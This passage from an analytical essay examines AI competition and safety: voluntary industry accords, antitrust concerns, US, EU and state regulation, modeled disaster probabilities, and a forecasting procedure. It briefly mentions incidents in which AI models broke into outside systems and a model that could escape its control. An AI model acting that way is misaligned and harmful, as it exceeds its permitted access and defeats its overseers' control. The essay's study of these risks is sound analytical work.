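- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the repairs.

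The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding." Because it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, Gan expects it not to slow the race.

Nobody enforces the accord, so it doesn't set a floor. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, it relies on companies to police themselves, without the penalties that backed the nuclear industry's inspections. The accord also doesn't bind Chinese developers, so a signatory that fears them has as much reason to hurry as before.

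Still, all five AI developers accepted the same list of controls, which makes it harder for any of them to argue that outside audits would put it at a disadvantage. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The agreement followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems, and political pressure after those incidents explains it better than competition does.

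### An antitrust suit over slowing down

A stricter agreement might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually leave customers paying more for less. Earlier in September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that month.

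Similar public statements are not enough to prove such an agreement, because several executives can each conclude that AI is moving too fast without promising one another anything. But the suit shows why the companies might avoid a firm commitment. In the AI race models, developers escape the race by agreeing on a common pace, and a court might treat that agreement as a cartel.

The companies disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Talks about testing methods carry less legal risk than talks about release dates, since better tests don't reduce what companies sell. A legal limit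 on the pace of AI development would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not colluding.

### What explains the companies' behavior

| Date | Event | Change in safety | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework | Stronger on paper | A promise to governments |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause about rivals | Permission to weaken safeguards | Competition |
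| April 2025 | The press reports shorter tests at OpenAI | Less time, with unclear results | Competition, perhaps with cheaper testing |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Weaker promise, same current safeguards | Competition and a lack of regulation |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | More caution about release | Technical difficulty |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the accord | Stronger on paper | Political pressure after incidents |

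None of these events clearly shows a company cutting a safeguard because a particular rival had cut the same one. Anthropic reacted to its rivals' speed, and no obvious round of copying followed its decision. OpenAI's most visible changes in the following months were toward more caution. However, outsiders can see policies and canceled releases much more easily than staffing, computing power for safety research, or warnings that managers ignored, so they could easily miss a race in the practices that companies don't publish.

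Competition seems to limit what any one company will promise. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Governments, which are also competing with each other, will decide whether to provide that help.

### How governments compete over AI rules

In *AI regulation*, Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold argue that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property law to promote their national interests, while companies try to play governments against one another or capture the rules. Governments must therefore balance two risks. The first is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company avoids strict rules by following one country's lax rules and still selling everywhere. The second is a fragmented market, in which every country insists on its own rules and each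 new set of requirements adds to companies' costs.

Countries with similar interests could reduce both risks by adopting common rules. But Lancieri and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the stakes are high and national interests differ, so governments may turn toward isolation instead. The United States has moved in that direction. At a February 2026 summit in India, its delegation promoted the "rejection of global governance" of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

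American politicians often cite competition with China as a reason for light regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples from the vice president, the defense secretary, members of both parties in the Senate, and industry lobbyists. The politicians are reacting to how fast China develops AI, as Anthropic reacted to its rivals' speed, so China's government has had this effect without having to weaken its own rules.

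### Rules that governments lowered, delayed or never adopted

A repealed rule, a delayed rule and a rule that never passed are different kinds of evidence about whether there is a race to the bottom. The clearest case of a lowered standard is in the United States, where President Trump, soon after taking office in January 2025, rescinded President Biden's executive order, which had required AI companies to report basic safety information.

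About 17 months later, Trump restored part of the oversight he had removed. An executive order he signed on June 2, 2026, invites companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that he delayed signing that draft after objections from industry, including Sacks. Newsday (2026) reported that he had worried a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

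The final order increased oversight compared with the rules in force the day before, but because of competition, the government cut the review period from the draft's 90 days to 30. The 90-day review was never adopted, so this is a fairly direct example of regulatory chill. It is unusually well documented, because both the draft and the president's reason for the delay became public. The final order is also voluntary, and the details of the review process are confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether 30 days is enough or how thoroughly the government uses the time.

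The European Union offers an example of delay. Its AI Act imposes special requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire, and many of these requirements were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay was partly due to technical difficulty, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. But the proposal was also part of a package intended to make European business more competitive. It did not change the Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which matter more for the AI race.

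### States that raised their standards

California and New York, by contrast, adopted new safety requirements for large AI developers. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought the bill closer to California's.

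By copying another state's standard, New York ended up with a law that was weaker than the bill its legislature had passed but stronger than having no law. A researcher would see a race to the bottom if they compared the final law only with the bill, but a race to the top if they compared it only with what had been in force before.

States have less reason to compete over these laws than over factories. A developer that wants to sell to Californians must follow California's rules even if it moves its offices to Texas, so a lax state gains little. But a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks, and companies can respond by promising less in them.

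The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025, Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium's supporters had argued that state laws would help China win the AI race. That December, an executive order created a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and linked that process to federal grants. In January 2026, the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

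Replacing state laws with a national one does not have to lower standards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June, combined a section on "federalization" with requirements for transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection. A national law could set minimum standards for every developer in the country. But if Congress or the courts removed state laws before a national law was in place, developers would have no minimum standards to meet, because of federal policy rather than states undercutting one another.

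### Is there an AI race to win?

All of this pressure depends on the belief that falling behind would be very harmful. Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that it would not be. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI development has no comparable endpoint. A country could turn a lead into lasting dominance only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival, which they consider a catastrophe rather than a victory.

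They also argue that AI knowledge leaks quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the model's success showed competitors which approach to pursue, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies can also learn from a rival's model by training on its answers. Anthropic has said that three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If leads disappear this quickly, governments gain very little by giving up safety to get them.

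Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security is what matters, but argues that weaker regulation would improve it only if a technological lead would last, rules seriously slow companies down, and the lead is valuable enough to outweigh the added danger. He rejects all three claims. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

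His evidence that regulation doesn't slow companies is weaker. He cites a study in which financial technology companies that joined a regulator's supervised testing program raised about 15% more funding. Such a program offers companies help and a kind of endorsement. The result, like the FDA's breakthrough program, suggests that cooperating with a regulator can be good for business, but it doesn't show that mandatory safety tests put no burden on companies.

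The most serious objection to all these arguments is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, might make a lead grow instead of shrink. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning. A rival that stays four months behind would therefore face a capability gap about ten times as large at the end as at the beginning.

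Arbel and Tokson acknowledge this possibility but expect progress to run into limits on hardware and electricity, where China has some advantages. They also argue that a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. They may be right, but a government might still fear what the leader could do in the meantime. Some technologies, including stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, have given their owners leads that lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads depended on manufacturing skills, which are much harder to copy than software.

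Commercial evidence doesn't settle how large the first-mover prize is either. Customers switch easily between AI models, and companies often trade places in the rankings. Yet OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, and Anthropic had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu. Investors who accept such figures may expect several companies to prosper, which would make the first-mover prize modest, or they may think each company has a fair chance of winning something much larger.

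Leaks could make companies less eager to race as well as less able to stay ahead. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could gain a lead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Real leaks take months and are incomplete, so some reason to race remains. But open publication would give dangerous capabilities to groups with no interest in safety.

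Even if Arbel and Tokson are right about the prize, their argument shows only that racing is unwise. Countries may still be racing, and Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that each country's investment can convince the other that the race is real.

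## Predicted risk when the assumptions change

Evidence from other industries casts doubt on several assumptions in AI race models, including that losers get nothing, that nobody enforces a minimum standard, and that a company escapes most of the harm it causes. The Armstrong model can show how much each assumption matters. In the baseline case, five teams compete with μ = 1 and full enmity, and none knows its own capability or any other team's. They choose a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of disaster. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

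| Change | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 80% |
| Two teams instead of five | 0.5 | 50% |
| Half the enmity | 0.4 | 60% |
| Safety costs half as much speed | 0.4 | 60% |
| An enforced floor of 0.7 | 0.7 | 30% |
| A private cost of 0.5 for causing a disaster | 0.53 | 47% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, so the table can't show which change would help most in practice. A floor of 0.3, for example, would reduce the risk less than halving enmity would. Combining changes can reduce the risk further. With half the enmity and a private cost of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

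Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 means a loser gets half of what the winner gets. In structural biology, losers received 21% fewer citations, which would correspond to an enmity of 0.21 and a 5% chance of disaster. Scientists expected to lose 59%, which would raise the chance of disaster to 66%. The higher estimate matters more because teams act on the prize they expect.

With a safety floor of 0.7, by contrast, all five teams would still prefer to be less safe, so they do exactly what the floor requires. A rule that products need approval before sale, as new drugs do, can have this effect.

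Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which has a different structure, is also sensitive to its assumptions. Its predicted 75% chance of catastrophe with three racing labs falls to 53% with two labs, or to 49% if arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning by half as much.

### A cost for the company that causes the disaster

In the original model, a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, whoever caused it. Suppose the team that caused it also loses *d*, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Armstrong and colleagues did not include this cost, and nobody has measured it for AI developers. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε:

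1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* − *d*(1 − *s*) to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se* − *d*(1 − *s*).
3. The team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning. If it wins, the added risk now costs it 1 + *d* instead of 1, so it loses ε(1 + *d*)/*n*.
4. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so [*se* − *d*(1 − *s*)]/μ = (1 + *d*)/*n*.

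Rearranging gives

*s* = [μ(1 + *d*)/*n* + *d*]/(*e* + *d*)

capped at 1. When *d* is 0, this is the original formula, μ/(*ne*). When *d* is 0.5, five teams choose (0.3 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.53.

The private loss makes winning with a risky AI less attractive and increases a team's expected loss from each cut in safety. If every team suffers the added loss, only the second effect remains, because a team can't avoid the loss by letting a rival win. The safety level is then μ(1 + *D*)/(*ne*), where *D* is the added loss to each team.

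| Added loss | Chance of disaster if only the responsible team bears it | Chance of disaster if every team bears it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 70% |
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 13% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

A moderate loss therefore reduces risk much more if it falls only on the team responsible. The two columns match at a loss of 4, four times the value of a successful AI, because completely safe teams never cause a disaster and so have no private loss to fear.

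The risk of shared harm may not deter rivals from racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals deciding when to release AGI. A catastrophe harms both equally, whoever releases first, so the harm cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. It doesn't cancel out completely in the Armstrong model, because a team that expects to win can still make its own AI safer.

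Shared harm can even speed up a race. Suppose a company believes its AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more the company wants to release first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium." If each company believes it is the safer one, both hurry.

By contrast, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back when the shared danger is high, because each can see and respond to what the other does.

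### What the calculation leaves out

The row for an enforced floor applies only if every team obeys. Suppose four teams keep to the 0.7 floor and the fifth secretly ignores it. The fifth does best with a safety level of about 0.45, which raises its chance of winning from 20% to 45%. The chance of disaster rises from 30% to 41%. If nobody enforces the floor and every team ignores it, the chance of disaster returns to 80%.

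The risk also rises when outsiders can't observe how safe a company's work is, because regulators can't enforce a minimum standard they can't check, and courts can't make a company pay for harm they can't trace to it. If courts could trace only half of all disasters, a private cost of 0.5 would deter teams only as much as a guaranteed cost of 0.25, and the chance of disaster would be 60% instead of 47%.

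Safety work that also improves the product lowers the risk. If a team earns back half the speed it gives up for safety, the predicted risk is 60%, as shown in the first table. If it earns back all of that speed, it has no reason to cut safety. However, developers may use some of the benefit to go faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how deployed systems could remain just as risky after a safety breakthrough. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs speed up, so the chance falls only to 66%.

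Some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for, which limits *d*. Suppose a successful AI is worth $1 trillion to a company that can lose at most $500 billion. Then *d* can't exceed 0.5, and a $50 trillion disaster deters the company no more than a $500 billion one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. Based on company finances in mid-2025, it concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, but that many AI startups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic have become much more valuable since then.

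If a disaster left no working courts, the company responsible would pay nothing extra, and the chance of disaster would be 80% again. Tan proposes that a company deposit money before releasing an AI and lose it if the AI has no independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. The deposit would act partly as a floor on safety, so it would need reliable inspectors.

The calculation also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Information in risky technology races* considers races in which the losers can cause one too. If all five teams released an AI with a safety level of 0.7 and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 83% instead of 30%.

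Developers may not respond to a private cost as the formula predicts. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, raising the maximum private risk from 60% to 90% made almost no difference. Doubling a fine might likewise have little effect if developers think mainly about their rivals.

Even the effect of having fewer teams is uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, agree with the Armstrong model that more competitors make a race more dangerous. But Polborn's later analysis, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), finds that two competitors are the worst case when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. In this model, the least cautious player determines the danger for everyone, and a small cut in safety is less likely to change the winner when there are many players. The gain from such a cut is about one and a half times as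 large with two players as with five.

### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster can begin by estimating the chance of disaster if developers maintain their standards and the chance if competition lowers them. The steps below help estimate how likely competition is to lower standards. They start with conditions that can limit a race, then turn to those that affect its strength.

1. Choose one kind of harm and identify who is competing. A company may be careful about a chatbot that insults customers and careless about a model that could escape its control, so the answers to the later questions can differ for each harm.

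2. Look for an enforced floor that covers this harm. Lower the estimate if a regulator blocks an unsafe model or a company pays a serious penalty for breaking a safety rule. A new law should lower it somewhat, and a voluntary accord very little. A company's call for regulation is also weak evidence of restraint. As UChicago Harris explains, firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals.

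3. Find out who checks safety, who chooses them and who pays them. Lower the estimate if a public body assigns the evaluators and they can inspect models used only inside the company. Raise it if companies start switching to more lenient evaluators.

4. Work out how much of the harm the company would bear. Court judgments, insurance terms and money deposited in advance are better evidence than statements about responsibility. Compare the likely loss with the value of winning, since a $1 billion judgment means little to a company that expects to gain $1 trillion. For a catastrophe that nobody could pay for, set this cost close to zero.

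5. Estimate the first-mover prize, including what developers believe it to be. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. Raise the estimate if leads last longer or customers find it harder to switch, for example because an AI agent has learned their habits. Lower it if companies that arrive second keep earning well. Choi and colleagues also find a race to the bottom more likely when rivals' technologies are similar. If only one product turns out to be safe, its maker gets the whole market anyway, so being first matters most when both are safe.

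6. Measure the safety-speed trade-off. Compare how long each company tests its models with how often it falls behind. Lower the estimate if careful developers keep pace, but only if their work addresses the harm chosen in the first step.

7. Watch how developers respond to one another, and record their promises, efforts and results separately. Raise the estimate if several companies cut the same safeguard soon after a rival does but don't copy its improvements. Early behavior deserves particular attention, because participants in the race game who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later. For countries, also watch the gap between them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

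8. Consider the number of developers last. Models disagree about its effect, so a merger or a new company should not move the estimate much by itself. An unusually reckless newcomer should raise it.

In the earlier example, the chance of disaster was 2% if standards held and 10% if competition drove them down. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely would put it at 6%. Suppose three companies then shorten the same safety test within weeks of one another. If the forecaster thinks this is three times as likely when competition is driving standards down, the probability that competition is doing so rises from 50% to 75%, and the forecast rises to 8%. If a regulator instead blocks an unsafe model, and the forecaster thinks this is three times as likely when standards hold, the forecast falls from 6% to 4%.

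The forecaster should count related observations only once. If all three companies shortened the test because a new tool made it faster, the cuts are weak evidence about competition, and the forecast should stay near 6%.
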